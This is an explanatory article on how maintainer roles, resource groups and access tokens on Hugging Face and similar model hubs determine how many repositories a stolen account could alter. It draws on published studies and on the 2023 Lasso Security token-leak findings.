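# Maintainer access to pre-trained model repositories and the risks of overly broad permissions

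## Model repositories, their maintainers and what "reach" means

A pre-trained model is a neural network that someone has already trained and published so that others can run or adapt it. Developers publish these models on model hubs, websites that host them for download. Hugging Face runs the largest hub. Each model there has its own repository, a versioned folder that holds its files, and each repository has one or more maintainers, the people or automated accounts that can change it. Maintainers often have permission to change many more repositories than they work on, so anyone who gains control of such an account can alter all of them.

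### What a repository holds and how it changes

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, compared a model package with an ordinary software package. Both contain code, a list of dependencies, documentation, a version and a licence. The model package also contains the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's output), the network's architecture, details of the training dataset, and measurements such as accuracy and speed. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, classified 15 model file formats and found that several, notably those built on Python's pickle format, can run code when a user loads them. Others, such as Safetensors, store only numbers.

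Hugging Face describes its repositories as version-controlled folders. They run on Git, which most software developers use to track changes to source code. A maintainer saves a set of file edits as a commit and pushes it to the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories*, the repository keeps every commit, and visitors can look through the history to see what each one changed.

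Git gives every commit an identifier, the commit hash, which it computes from the commit's contents and the hash of the commit before it. Different contents produce a different hash, so each hash identifies one version of the repository. A branch is a name for a line of commits, and the name moves forward whenever someone adds a commit to that line. The default branch on Hugging Face is called main. Users who request a model without naming a version receive whatever main holds at that moment, but if they specify a commit hash, they receive the same files every time. Someone who wants to suggest a change without altering main can open a pull request, which takes effect only when someone with write access to the repository merges it.

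On Hugging Face, a push to main amounts to a release unless a repository's maintainers add a separate publishing step. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues noted in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (2022) that the hub versions models by commit and does not require a release tag. Older software registries separate changing the code from publishing a release. On npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, a programmer may contribute to a package's source code without having the right to publish a new version.

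### Why many users depend on a few repositories

Jiang and colleagues counted 60,904 public models on Hugging Face in 2022. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports 2,669,509 public model repositories as of 28 February 2026. Few of them are widely used. Hugging Face's March 2026 review of the hub reported that about half of all models had fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the 200 most downloaded, 0.01% of the models, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026).

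A model can have more downloads than users. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the counts of small models, since a testing program may fetch the same file again with every run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) nevertheless treats filtered downloads as by far the most reliable measure of open model use, because there are few others. The exact share of the top 200 is somewhat uncertain, but downloads are too concentrated for this kind of inflation to be the whole explanation.

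Cost is one reason people reuse models. A team that cannot afford to train a large network starts from someone else's and continues training it on its own data, which is called fine-tuning. In 2023 Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face, and most of them worked this way. They tended to choose models from large technology companies, and most took popularity as a sign that a model deserved trust, so a repository with many users attracts more. Twelve interviews cannot establish how common this reuse is, but the number of derived models also suggests that it is widespread. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

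The most downloaded repository may not be the one that most others build on. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a survey of about two million models, the most downloaded was a small model that detects indecent images, published under the account name Falconsai, while FLUX.1-dev, published by the organization black-forest-labs, had the most direct descendants. An attacker who wanted to affect running applications would choose a different target from one who wanted to affect other people's new models.

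### Open, gated and commercial hubs

How much an account's permissions matter depends on what other checks a change must pass before it reaches the public. In a 2022 study, Jiang and colleagues searched the web for model hubs, kept eight that had a website and accessible documentation, and sorted them by who may contribute.

| Type of hub | Who may contribute | Review by hub staff | Examples, with models hosted in 2022 |
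|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may add a model; changing an existing one takes permission on its repository | None before publication | Hugging Face (60,904) |
| Gated | Outsiders may submit models | Staff check each submission against the hub's criteria | TensorFlow Hub (1,273), Model Zoo (1,211), PyTorch Hub (48), ONNX Model Zoo (11), Modelhub (6) |
| Commercial | Only the hub's own staff | Models must meet the hub's criteria | NVIDIA NGC (450), MATLAB Model Hub (60) |

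On a gated hub, someone who steals a contributor's password can submit a bad model, but staff still have to accept it. That protection may not extend to later versions. TensorFlow Hub also required approval for updates, whereas PyTorch Hub versioned its models much as Hugging Face does. On a commercial hub, the thief would need a staff account.

Open hubs publish changes to models without anyone reviewing them first. Hugging Face scans files for malware and offers optional safeguards such as signed commits, but write permissions are the main protection against strangers altering someone else's model. An account can have write permission for reasons unrelated to its user's work. In 2023, for example, a member with write rights in an organization (a shared account that owns repositories) could change every model the organization owned.

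It seems plausible that gating reduces risk, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure this. They lacked the access needed to examine the security of gated and commercial hubs in practice, and argued from the design that a smaller, trusted set of contributors makes a malicious change less likely. They also said that gating means fewer contributors and less innovation, and compared the choice to that between Apple's app store and Android's. The hub sizes in the table fit that account, though Hugging Face differs from the others in more than its openness.

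### From npm to model hubs: three meanings of reach

Researchers had worried about powerful maintainers before model hubs became popular. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, studied npm, where packages routinely rely on other packages, which rely on more packages in turn. They defined the maintainers of a package *p*, written M(*p*), as all users with publishing rights for it. The reach of a package, PR(*p*), is the set of packages that depend on it, directly or through a chain. The reach of a maintainer *m* is the union of these sets over all of the maintainer's packages:

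MR(*m*) = ⋃ PR(*p*), for every *p* with *m* ∈ M(*p*).

Zimmermann and colleagues needed a separate measure of reach for maintainers because a developer may split one piece of work across many tiny packages. Each package then looks unimportant, but the account that publishes them all is a valuable target. The formula counts the packages that depend on a maintainer's work, not the packages the maintainer controls, so a person with a hundred packages that nobody uses has a reach of zero. The researchers counted packages per maintainer separately. By their measure of reach, 20 maintainers together could affect more than half of npm.

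*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) suggests that an attacker may prefer to target a maintainer who owns many packages, because that person may not have time to keep each one secure.

When Jiang and colleagues carried the idea over to Hugging Face in 2022, its meaning shifted. They described maintainers' reach as the number of packages per maintainer, which is what the npm study had kept apart from reach. They then drew their graph from commit histories, the record of who has changed which repository, and presented it as showing how many repositories each maintainer has access to. One term thus covered what depends on an account's work, what the account may change and what it has changed. Separate names help:

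- *Granted reach* is the set of repositories that an account's permissions let it change.
- *Exercised reach* is the set of repositories that the account has in fact changed.
- *Downstream reach* is the set of users and derived models that take content from the repositories the account can change.

Suppose an organization owns 20 model repositories. Dana joins to maintain two of them, and an administrator, to save time, gives her write permission on all 20. Over a year she commits to her two models and fixes a typo in the documentation of a third. Her granted reach is 20 repositories and her exercised reach is three. Other people have published 600 models fine-tuned from the organization's 20, but only ten of those derive from the three she has changed. Her downstream reach includes all 600, along with everyone who downloads any of the 20 models. A researcher who reads the commit history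 will count only three repositories, although a thief who obtains her password can alter all 20.

Commit histories are public and easy to collect, but they don't record unused permissions, so they tend to understate what a stolen account could do. They can also overstate it, because a former member's commits stay in the history after an administrator has removed the member's access.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "domain" for the set of objects that a user or program may currently access directly. Granted reach is the part of that domain which the account may change. The paper also points out that checking a person's current access is not enough to determine whether they could get at a file. One must also check whether the person may change the list of those who have access, who may change that right, and so on. If Dana were an administrator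 who could assign herself new rights, her granted reach would include repositories on which she holds no permission today.

Downstream reach is best read as an upper limit on who could receive a bad change. An existing fine-tuned model has its own copy of the weights, so later changes to the original do not affect it. The change reaches anyone who downloads the original afterwards. Some derived models are adapters, small add-ons that need the original model each time they run, so they remain exposed. npm packages are similar, because npm fetches a package's dependencies at each installation and may fetch newer versions unless the developer has fixed them.

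### Least privilege

The usual remedy for a gap like Dana's, between 20 repositories and two, is the principle of least privilege. The standard wording, from the part of the same 1975 paper titled *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error, and that it shortens an investigation because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. If a harmful file turned up in one of the 20 repositories and only its two maintainers could write there, the organization would have two accounts to examine.

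Least privilege limits an account to the access its job requires, and some jobs require a lot. An automated account that publishes every new version of all 20 models needs write access to all 20, so least privilege permits it. The principle also doesn't protect the repositories an account does need. Even with correct permissions, Dana can ruin her own two models, and so can anyone who steals her password. For that case the paper describes a different principle, separation of privilege, which requires two keys held by different people for an action, so that one deception or breach of trust is not enough to carry it out.

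There is also an argument for giving Dana full access, as the administrator did. Narrow permissions need changing whenever the job changes, and Saltzer and Schroeder themselves warned that people make mistakes with protection mechanisms that do not match how they think about their goals. If narrow access is too hard to manage, colleagues may adopt worse habits, such as sharing one powerful account. The strength of this argument depends on the tools a hub provides for managing access.

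### Who misuses the access

A rogue maintainer can abuse legitimate permissions to make a harmful change to a model. A well-known case of such abuse involved the npm package event-stream, whose original maintainer no longer needed it and handed it to a volunteer who turned out to be malicious. Zimmermann and colleagues call this package takeover, in which an attacker persuades a maintainer to grant publishing rights.

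An attacker who steals an innocent maintainer's account can act in that maintainer's name. In July 2018 an attacker who had obtained a maintainer's credentials published a malicious version of the npm package eslint-scope, which tried to send users' files to a remote server. On a model hub, an attacker may not need a password. Zhao and colleagues list leaked authentication tokens, the secret strings that programs use to log in, as a way to act under the name of a trusted account.

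A rogue employee with access to the hub's servers could replace a stored file directly, without a maintainer's permission or password, and the change might not appear in the repository's commit history. Jiang and colleagues observed in 2022 that many open hubs did not properly check that users download the same file the maintainer uploaded. Narrower permissions for maintainers limit the harm from the first two kinds of attacker, but not from a rogue employee.

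Writers on the subject often sort attackers into insiders and outsiders, but these terms are misleading on model hubs. Jiang and colleagues define an insider as someone within the hub's own organization. On an open hub, that makes the hub's staff insiders and the maintainers of its repositories outsiders, while on gated and commercial hubs, maintainers who can edit repositories count as insiders. A page later, they warn that misbehaviour by maintainers can become an insider attack, even though they are discussing Hugging Face, an open hub. Both usages make some sense, since Dana is an outsider to Hugging Face but an insider to the organization whose models she can change.

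## How organization roles decide what a member can change

One decision by an administrator gave Dana permission to change 20 repositories. On Hugging Face, administrators make that decision by assigning each member a role, which is a named set of permissions. Hugging Face has added roles since 2022, and paying customers can now limit a role to part of an organization. How much a thief could change with one stolen account therefore depends on the roles an organization uses and, in part, on the plan it pays for.

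### Accounts and roles

On Hugging Face, a personal account holds the repositories one user develops, while an organization account brings personal accounts together to manage shared repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Organizations*, the shared repositories include models, datasets and Spaces (hosted applications, often demonstrations of a model), so a member's role can extend to training data.

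When Jiang and colleagues examined the hub in 2022, a personal account had only one role, author, which belonged to the account's owner. Two people who wanted to maintain a model on equal terms needed an organization. Otherwise, one of them had to send every change as a pull request for the other to merge.

Members keep their personal accounts when they join an organization, and one account can hold roles in several organizations, with the permissions of each. If someone has write permission in three organizations, an attacker who takes over that person's account can change repositories in all three.

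In 2022 an organization could give each member one of three roles. Readers could see its private and public repositories but had to open a pull request to suggest a change. Writers could change any of its repositories, and admins could also change the account's settings. Every role applied to the whole organization, so an admin could not make someone a writer on two models and a reader on the rest.

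By September 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations*, there was also a contributor role, which gives members write permission on repositories they created. By June 2026, Hugging Face had added a fifth role, no_access, for members whose membership alone does not let them use the organization's repositories.

| Organization role | Repositories the member can change | Creating, renaming and deleting | Organization settings |
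|---|---|---|---|
| no_access | None | None | No access |
| read | None directly | None | Can view the profile and member list |
| contributor | Those the member created | Can create repositories and then manage only those | Can view |
| write | All | Can create, rename or delete any repository | Can view |
| admin | All | Can create, rename or delete any repository | Can change the profile and manage members |

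Writers can edit or delete files in a web browser or push commits with Git. They can also rename or delete repositories that colleagues created, so a careless or hostile member could remove a model from the hub.

The contributor role is much narrower because it lets members change only the repositories they created, but the creator may not be the person who works on a repository now. If Dana takes over two models from a colleague who has moved to another project, she cannot change either of them as a contributor, while the colleague still can. Two contributors also cannot share the upkeep of a model, because only one of them created it. In both cases an administrator would be tempted to grant the write role, which again gives access to all 20 repositories.

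An admin's access is harder to limit. Admins have write permission on everything and also manage members and their roles, so they can give any other account write permission. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of indirect access.

### The 2023 finding on least privilege

In 2023 Jiang and colleagues concluded that organizations on Hugging Face violate the principle of least privilege, because a member with the write role can modify any model the organization owns. They reached this conclusion with STRIDE, a method that Microsoft developed for finding threats to a computer system. The letters stand for six kinds of threat:

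- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying an action one has taken
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have

The analysts first draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, marking the people involved and the trust boundaries, where data passes from one party's control to another's. They then work out which of the six threats could arise at each boundary.

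Two of the researchers built the diagram from Hugging Face's public documentation. They chose one main trust boundary, between what users control and what Hugging Face controls internally, and considered four of the threats, leaving out information disclosure and denial of service. To check the diagram, they created and used models on the hub from individual accounts and as contributors to organizations. They identified six features that reduce risk, including the permission system, which they matched with elevation of privilege.

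The researchers measured the use of some other features and found, for instance, that 199 of 6,243 organizations had verified their identity with Hugging Face. They made no such count for permissions, so they established what the rules allowed but not how many organizations had members with more access than they needed.

"Elevation of privilege" is also a slightly awkward label. A member who uses the write role to edit a colleague's model has gained no new rights, since the administrator had already granted them. The label fits better when an outsider takes over the account of someone who maintains one model and finds that the account can change every model. The danger comes from the breadth of the original grant, which an attacker can exploit without breaking the permission system.

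An organization could already follow least privilege in 2023 by making most members readers and having a few writers merge their pull requests, but this created work for the writers. It could also split its models among several smaller organizations, but the models would then appear under different names. Neither approach would have let Dana publish directly to only two of an organization's 20 models while keeping them all under the organization's own name.

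The literal statement in the 2023 paper still matches Hugging Face's definition of the write role, which covers all of an organization's repositories. Administrators now have alternatives, including the contributor role, which Hugging Face does not tie to a paid plan, and resource groups, which do require one. The finding still holds for an organization that gives everyone the write role.

Some organizations have little reason to give members less than write access. A guide from Kode With Klossy, a coding camp, instructs students to create an organization named after their final project, add their teammates and set each person's role to write. If the organization holds only that project, everyone needs access to everything in it, and the write role is about right. In a company with hundreds of models, the same practice would give each new employee control over all of them.

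### Resource groups

A resource group is a set of an organization's repositories with its own list of members and roles. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, the roles are read, contributor, write and admin, and they work much as they do for a whole organization but cover only the group's repositories. A group admin can also add and remove members of the group and change their roles. If Dana's administrator puts her two models in a group, gives her the write role there and gives her the read role in the organization as a whole, her roles let her change two repositories instead of 20.

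Resource groups require a Team or Enterprise plan. The no_access role is meant to be used with these groups, for members who should see only part of an organization's work. A reader can see every private repository that is not in a group, while a contractor with the no_access role can use only the groups to which an administrator adds them. Enterprise organizations can also add service accounts to a group. These are automated accounts that belong to the organization and not to any employee, and Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced them in June 2026.

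A repository can belong to only one resource group, which makes it awkward to give someone access to just one model in a group. In a forum thread, *How to use Gated User Access*, a customer on the Team plan described a finance department whose private models were all in one group. Someone outside the department needed one of the models, but adding them to the group would have given them access to all of its models, including any added later. The customer tried approving the person through gated access, a feature that controls who may download a model, but the person still got an error saying the page did not exist.

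Hugging Face's support staff suggested moving the model to a new group, then adding all the existing members and the newcomer to it. The customer agreed that this would work but pointed out that resource groups had no reusable lists of members, so when someone left the finance department, an administrator would have to remove that person from each group separately. The case concerned read permission, but the same rule governs write permission. An administrator who wants to avoid the upkeep can add the newcomer to the original group, which gives that person access to far more than the job requires.

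Companies that manage staff through a central directory can avoid some of this work. Hugging Face can link a resource group to a group in the company's directory, which then controls who belongs. Organizations can also assign groups through single sign-on, which lets employees log in with their company account. Hugging Face's *User Management* describes these assignments as additive, so a person who matches several rules joins all the corresponding groups. An employee can therefore gain access to five groups through five separate rules, each reasonable by itself, without anyone deciding that they should have access to all five.

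Another setting, auto-join, can widen access much faster. When an administrator turns it on for a group, Hugging Face immediately adds the organization's current members at a role the administrator selects, then adds new members as they arrive. The administrator can include everyone or leave out people with the no_access role. If the selected role is write, the group no longer limits who can change its models. Putting a private repository in a group hides it from the rest of the organization, and auto-join at the read role lets colleagues see it again without letting them change it.

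Organization admins can invite an external collaborator from a private repository's settings. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, that person gets read or write access to the repository's resource group. An invitation sent from one model's settings therefore covers every model in its group. Group admins can also send these invitations if an organization admin enables the option, which is off by default.

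Control over groups also affects how far access can spread. Organization admins can manage every group and move repositories between them. In September 2025, Hugging Face described group admins as able to transfer repositories in and out of their own groups. By July 2026, it described them as controlling repositories already in the group and mentioned moving repositories only as a power of organization admins. The new wording may reflect a software change that removes one way for group admins to extend their group's reach, or it may only correct the older description.

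By default, only organization admins can create groups, but they can extend this right to writers, contributors or all members. Someone who creates a group through the website becomes its admin. The risk is limited because a new group starts out empty, and only an organization admin can move the organization's existing models into it.

According to an unofficial answer in the forum thread *is the any APIs to list the private models in the org*, every member can see every private model if the organization has no resource groups. With groups, an administrator who wants to find out who has access has to list the models, find the group each one belongs to, look up the group's members and combine the results. The person who asked the question then reported that his access token could list the groups only after he gave it permission to change them. He thought this was a bug. If he was right about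 the cause, an organization had to give any program that checked its permissions more access than checking requires.

### Whether an organization-wide write role applies inside a group

Hugging Face's documentation does not state outright whether a member with the organization-wide write role can still change a model after an administrator places it in a resource group the member does not belong to.

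Several passages suggest that an organization role alone does not let a member change a group's repositories. Members need to join a group to access its repositories, and their role in the group "determines their permissions for the group's repositories". A group's private repositories are also invisible to everyone outside the group. The finance customer's experience is consistent with this, since a member of the organization got an error when trying to open a private model in a group. However, that person's organization role is unknown, and they were trying to view the model, not change it.

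This conflicts with the definition of the organization's write role, which covers all of the organization's repositories, with no exception for those in groups. The conflict hardly matters for private models, because Dana presumably cannot change a model that she cannot find. It matters more for public models, because outside users download them and the rule that hides private repositories does not protect a public model in a group, which anyone can see.

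The group role probably takes precedence. Otherwise, a group would not protect public models from organization-wide writers, even though Hugging Face offers groups so that teams can work on independent sets of repositories. This is an inference, but an administrator can avoid relying on it by giving members the read or no_access role in the organization and granting write permission only through groups. The outcome is then the same under either rule. An administrator who wants to keep organization-wide writers can check which rule applies by trying to edit a public model in a group from a test account.

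### A worked example: 30 members and 200 repositories

An example organization has 30 members and 200 model repositories. Leaving admins aside for now, one way to compare permission schemes is to count the member-repository pairs in which the member can change the repository. This count equals the sum of all members' granted reach.

If all 30 members have the write role, there are 30 × 200 = 6,000 pairs.

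Now suppose the organization divides its members into five teams of six and its repositories into five resource groups of 40. Each team has the write role in one group, and members have no other write permission. Each group accounts for 6 × 40 = 240 member-repository pairs with write permission, so there are 1,200 in total. If members kept an organization-wide write role and it applied inside groups, the total would return to 6,000.

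Finally, suppose everyone has the contributor role and each repository's creator is one of the 30 members. Only the creator can then change each repository, which gives 200 pairs, or fewer if some creators have left.

An organization admin can change all 200 repositories under any of these schemes, so each admin who is not among the 30 members adds 200 pairs. The table shows the effect of three such admins.

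| | All have write | Five teams with groups | All have contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without admins | 6,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Average granted reach per member | 200 | 40 | about 7 |
| Pairs with three added admins | 6,600 | 1,800 | 800 |
| Average granted reach across all 33 accounts | 200 | about 55 | about 24 |
| Accounts that can change a given repository | 33 | 9 | 4 |

The average across all 33 accounts is the number of repositories a thief could expect to control after taking over one account at random. Resource groups reduce that number from 200 to about 55, and contributor roles reduce it to about 24. But thieves do not choose at random, and one who takes over an admin's account gets all 200 repositories whatever roles the other members have. Under the contributor scheme, the three admins hold 600 of the 800 pairs, so cutting the number of admins would lower the average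 more than narrowing anyone else's role.

If the organization promotes an existing member instead of adding a separate admin, the increase is smaller. It is zero where everyone already has write permission, 160 under the team scheme, and about 193 under the contributor scheme for a member who created an average number of repositories.

Small exceptions can undo much of the gain from groups. If someone from another team needs one model and an administrator adds that person to the model's group as a writer, the total rises by 40 pairs, only one of which is needed. Moving the model to its own group, with its six existing maintainers and the newcomer, adds only one pair but leaves an extra group to maintain. Turning on auto-join at the write role for one of the five groups gives the 24 members of the other teams write access to its 40 repositories, which adds 960 pairs to the original 1,200.

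The scheme with the fewest pairs is not necessarily the best. Suppose each model needs two maintainers, which requires 400 pairs. The team scheme provides 1,200, three times as many as necessary. The contributor scheme provides only 200, so one of each model's two maintainers cannot update it. Resource groups could match the need exactly, but only if all the models in a group have the same two maintainers, because everyone with the write role in a group can change everything in it. The organization would then need a separate group for each set of two maintainers, or 200 groups if no two models had the same maintainers.

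### Hubs hosted on GitHub

ONNX Model Zoo and Model Zoo, two of the gated hubs that Jiang and colleagues studied, distribute their models through GitHub and depend on its security features. Their maintainers hold GitHub repository permissions, which GitHub assigns differently than Hugging Face does.

According to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, an organization can give individual members, teams and outside collaborators different levels of access to its repositories. The levels are also finer. The triage role, below write, is for people who manage issues and pull requests but can't change the code, and the maintain role, above write, is for project managers. An administrator could make Dana a writer on two repositories without creating a group for them, and could give the finance department's outsider access to one model without moving it. In the example of 200 models with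 two maintainers each, GitHub's roles can grant exactly the 400 pairs required.

GitHub also lets more people admit others. According to GitHub's *Adding outside collaborators to repositories in your organization*, anyone with admin access to a repository can add an outside collaborator to it, whereas on Hugging Face this power starts with the organization's admins. GitHub repository admins can therefore bring in help without asking for a wider role, but an organization has to monitor more people to know who might let someone in.

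The highest roles in the two systems are similar. GitHub gives an organization's owners complete access to all of its repositories and teams, so each separate owner would add the same 200 pairs as a Hugging Face admin.

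## How tokens and automated accounts carry a maintainer's access

A member's role determines what they may change, but members often use programs to make those changes. Training scripts upload new weights, and build systems publish a model whenever someone edits its code. On Hugging Face, these programs usually authenticate with an access token, which works in place of the owner's password. Anyone who copies the token has the same access as the program.

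### The rule for a token's reach

According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, the hub offers three types of token. A read token lets a program view and download whatever the token's owner can. A write token also lets the program change whatever the owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources and actions its owner selects, such as one model in one organization. Hugging Face has also called the read and write types "classic" tokens.

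No token can exceed its owner's rights. When a program tries to change a repository, the change goes through only if the token's own permissions allow it and the owner's role allows it too. Let *G*(*u*) be the granted reach of a user *u*, and let *S*(*t*) be the set of repositories that the settings of a token *t* allow it to change. The token can then change

*W*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) ∩ *G*(*u*),

which means the repositories that are in both sets. If Dana gives a program a read token, *S*(*t*) is empty, and the program cannot change her models even though she can. If she makes a fine-grained token with write permission on a colleague's model that she can only read, *S*(*t*) contains the model but *G*(*u*) does not, so the token cannot change it either.

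A write token's scope, *S*(*t*), covers every repository on the hub, so what the token can change, *W*(*t*), equals what its owner can change, *G*(*u*). The token therefore works in every organization where the owner can change at least one repository.

A write token's access also changes whenever its owner's roles do. If Dana joins another organization as a writer, the token she saved on a server last year can also write to that organization's models, even though the token hasn't changed. If an administrator later makes her a reader there, the token loses write access to those models.

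### A token for one job that reaches 205 repositories

Suppose a researcher can change 40 repositories in a university laboratory's organization, 150 in a company's and 10 in a volunteer project's, plus 5 in a personal account. Each repository belongs to only one account, so the numbers simply add up:

40 + 150 + 10 + 5 = 205.

The researcher writes a program that uploads one of the volunteer project's models after each training run and gives it a write token. The program needs to change one repository, but its token can change 205. Other choices would have given it much less:

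| Token given to the program | Repositories it can change |
|---|---|
| Read token | 0 |
| Write token | 205 |
| Write token, if the company's organization refuses classic tokens | 55 |
| Fine-grained token with write permission on the volunteer project's organization | 10 |
| Fine-grained token with write permission on the one model | 1 |

The company has the most at risk because it owns 150 of the 205 repositories, yet the program is unrelated to the company. Even if its administrators assigned every role carefully, they still depend on the researcher to protect a token for an unpaid project. If the company has a paid plan, they can see the token in a list, which Hugging Face suggests checking for "overly broad access scopes". On the Enterprise plan, they can also revoke the token's access to their own organization, but it would still work on the other 55 repositories.

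Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, such as one for a laptop, one for an online notebook and one for a server. The owner can then cancel one without interrupting the others. But if all three are write tokens, each would still cover 205 repositories, and a thief could steal one from any of three places.

Maintainers may still choose a write token because it takes one decision to create and keeps working when they start a new project. Hugging Face also acknowledged in 2024 that fine-grained tokens could not yet do everything that classic ones could. A fine-grained token can also be broad. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions, including one called Full Access, and users can attach organizations to a preset with one click. A researcher who chose Full Access and attached all three organizations would presumably be back at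 or near 205.

### What Lasso Security found in 2023

The security company Lasso Security has published the best-known evidence on what leaked tokens could do. In November 2023, its researchers searched for Hugging Face tokens that people had published by mistake, usually by leaving them in code. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes the method. Hugging Face's tokens have a recognizable format, so the researchers searched GitHub and Hugging Face for text that matched it. GitHub displayed only the first 100 of thousands of matches, so they split the search into many narrower ones to see the rest.

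The team then checked which tokens still worked by running each one through a Hugging Face function that identifies a token's owner. For a working token, it returned the owner's name and email address, the token's permissions, and the organizations the owner belonged to, with the owner's permissions in each. The team used the token's scope and the owner's roles, the two parts of the rule above, to list the models and datasets each user could access.

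The search found 1,681 valid tokens, which together gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations. Of these tokens, 655 (about 39%) had write permission, and 77 of the 655 (fewer than 5% of all valid tokens) could write to an organization's repositories. The other 578 write tokens presumably covered only their owners' personal repositories.

Several press accounts turned the 655 users into organizations:

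- TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reported that 655 organizations' tokens had write permissions.
- *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a newsletter article, referred to over 600 accounts belonging to organizations.
- The Register's report, in the extract that appears in Slashdot's *Exposed Hugging Face API Tokens Offered Full Access To Meta's Llama 2*, described the 655 as the "vast majority of cases" and counted 77 exposed organizations.

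The phrase "vast majority" fits only if 655 is divided by the 723 organizations, which gives 91%, but the 655 are tokens and should be divided by the total of 1,681 tokens. The 77 are also tokens. One token might cover several organizations, and several might cover the same one, so the number of organizations whose models Lasso could have changed is unknown. Lanyado probably caused the confusion by introducing the 723 organizations and then beginning the next sentence with "among these accounts". SecurityWeek avoided the mistake by quoting his sentence.

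The correct figures make the typical leak look less serious than the headlines did. Most leaked tokens could not change anything, and most of those that could were unlikely to affect an organization. The researcher with 205 repositories resembles the 77 more than the other 1,604. But the 77 included people with write access to EleutherAI, which publishes the Pythia models, and to BigScience Workshop, which published Bloom. Lasso also had write access to the organization that publishes Meta's Llama 2, and proved it by creating a repository there named "test". Its researchers could write to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads, and estimated they could have copied more than 10,000 private models.

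Lasso sells security services and had a commercial reason to stress the danger, which shows in the post's language, but its counts come from checking each token directly. The counts cover only tokens that people had left in public, so the proportions can't be assumed to hold for all tokens in use. Careful owners may be more likely both to choose narrow tokens and to keep them secret.

The team also tried organization tokens, an older kind of credential that belonged to an organization rather than a person. Hugging Face had announced that it no longer supported them, and its Python library rejected them. But the hub still accepted them for read access, and the researchers used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it.

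### What Hugging Face changed, and how often tokens still leak

Lasso contacted the affected users and organizations, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day. Hugging Face told TechTarget it had invalidated all the tokens the researchers found. It attributed the leak to users who had posted their own tokens and advised people not to publish them. Lanyado thought Hugging Face shared the responsibility. He pointed out that GitHub already revoked its own tokens when they appeared in public code. He wanted Hugging Face to search for leaked tokens continuously and cancel them or warn their owners.

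The company has since moved much closer to his position. It told TechTarget that it was working with GitHub to stop valid tokens from appearing in public code and would give companies finer control over token permissions. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to credentials that users had stored with their Spaces, the applications it hosts, and suspected that the intruders had seen some of them. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* said that the company had revoked a number of tokens, improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens, removed organization tokens completely to make actions easier to trace, and made fine-grained tokens the default. Keeping tokens out of public code would not have protected users in that case, because Hugging Face held the credentials. The same was true in July 2026, when a breach led the company to revoke affected tokens and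 advise all users to replace theirs, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Hugging Face (2024) announced in September that its platform would use TruffleHog, an open-source tool that finds secrets in files and checks whether they are real. Tokens can also appear elsewhere online, and the hub now lets anyone who finds one report it, even someone with no rights over the account or organization. Hugging Face immediately cancels the token everywhere and emails its owner. This goes further than an administrator's revocation, which would leave the researcher's token working on 55 repositories.

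In 2024, Hugging Face said it planned to retire classic read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do the same things. In mid-2026, its documentation still offered both classic types, although it recommended fine-grained tokens for production use, and organizations on the Team and Enterprise plans could refuse the classic ones. A write token created today gives a user the same access as one created in 2023.

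People still publish tokens in large numbers. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted more than 130,000 leaks of Hugging Face keys on public GitHub in 2025, about as many as in 2024. Its count of all leaked secrets rose by 34% in 2025, to 28.6 million, so Hugging Face keys became a smaller share of the total. The Hugging Face figure does not show whether the danger has grown since Lasso's study, because GitGuardian counted a year of leaks on GitHub alone, whereas Lasso searched two sites and counted tokens that still worked when it tested them. GitGuardian also did not report how many of the keys had write access. Scanning and automatic cancellation act after someone publishes a token, so they could shorten its useful life to a few minutes without reducing the number of leaks.

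### The Safetensors conversion bot

Programs can also have their own hub accounts, called bots. A bot acts through a token, and the same rule limits it. Hugging Face lets its service accounts use only fine-grained tokens.

The Safetensors conversion bot affected models in repositories it had no permission to change. Hugging Face released Safetensors, its weights-only format, in 2022. To help people switch, it ran a web service that converted models from the format of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. When a user entered the name of a repository, the service loaded the PyTorch file and wrote a Safetensors copy, and a bot named SFconvertbot opened a pull request to add the copy to the repository. A maintainer could merge, close or ignore the request.

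*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) explained that anyone could request a conversion of any public model, even one they did not own. At first the pull request came from the requester's account. In March 2023 Hugging Face switched to the dedicated bot, so a stranger's request then reached the maintainers under the name of Hugging Face's own account.

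A weakness in the conversion program was already known by then. PyTorch files traditionally use the pickle format, which can run code when a file is loaded, and the service had to load files that a stranger might have prepared. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security consultancy's audit of the Safetensors software, reported that a malicious model could therefore run code on the machine doing the conversion. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face used the program on its hub, or with what protection. They recommended a warning in the short term, and in the longer term they advised Hugging Face either to load files in a restricted mode that accepts only weights or to remove the program.

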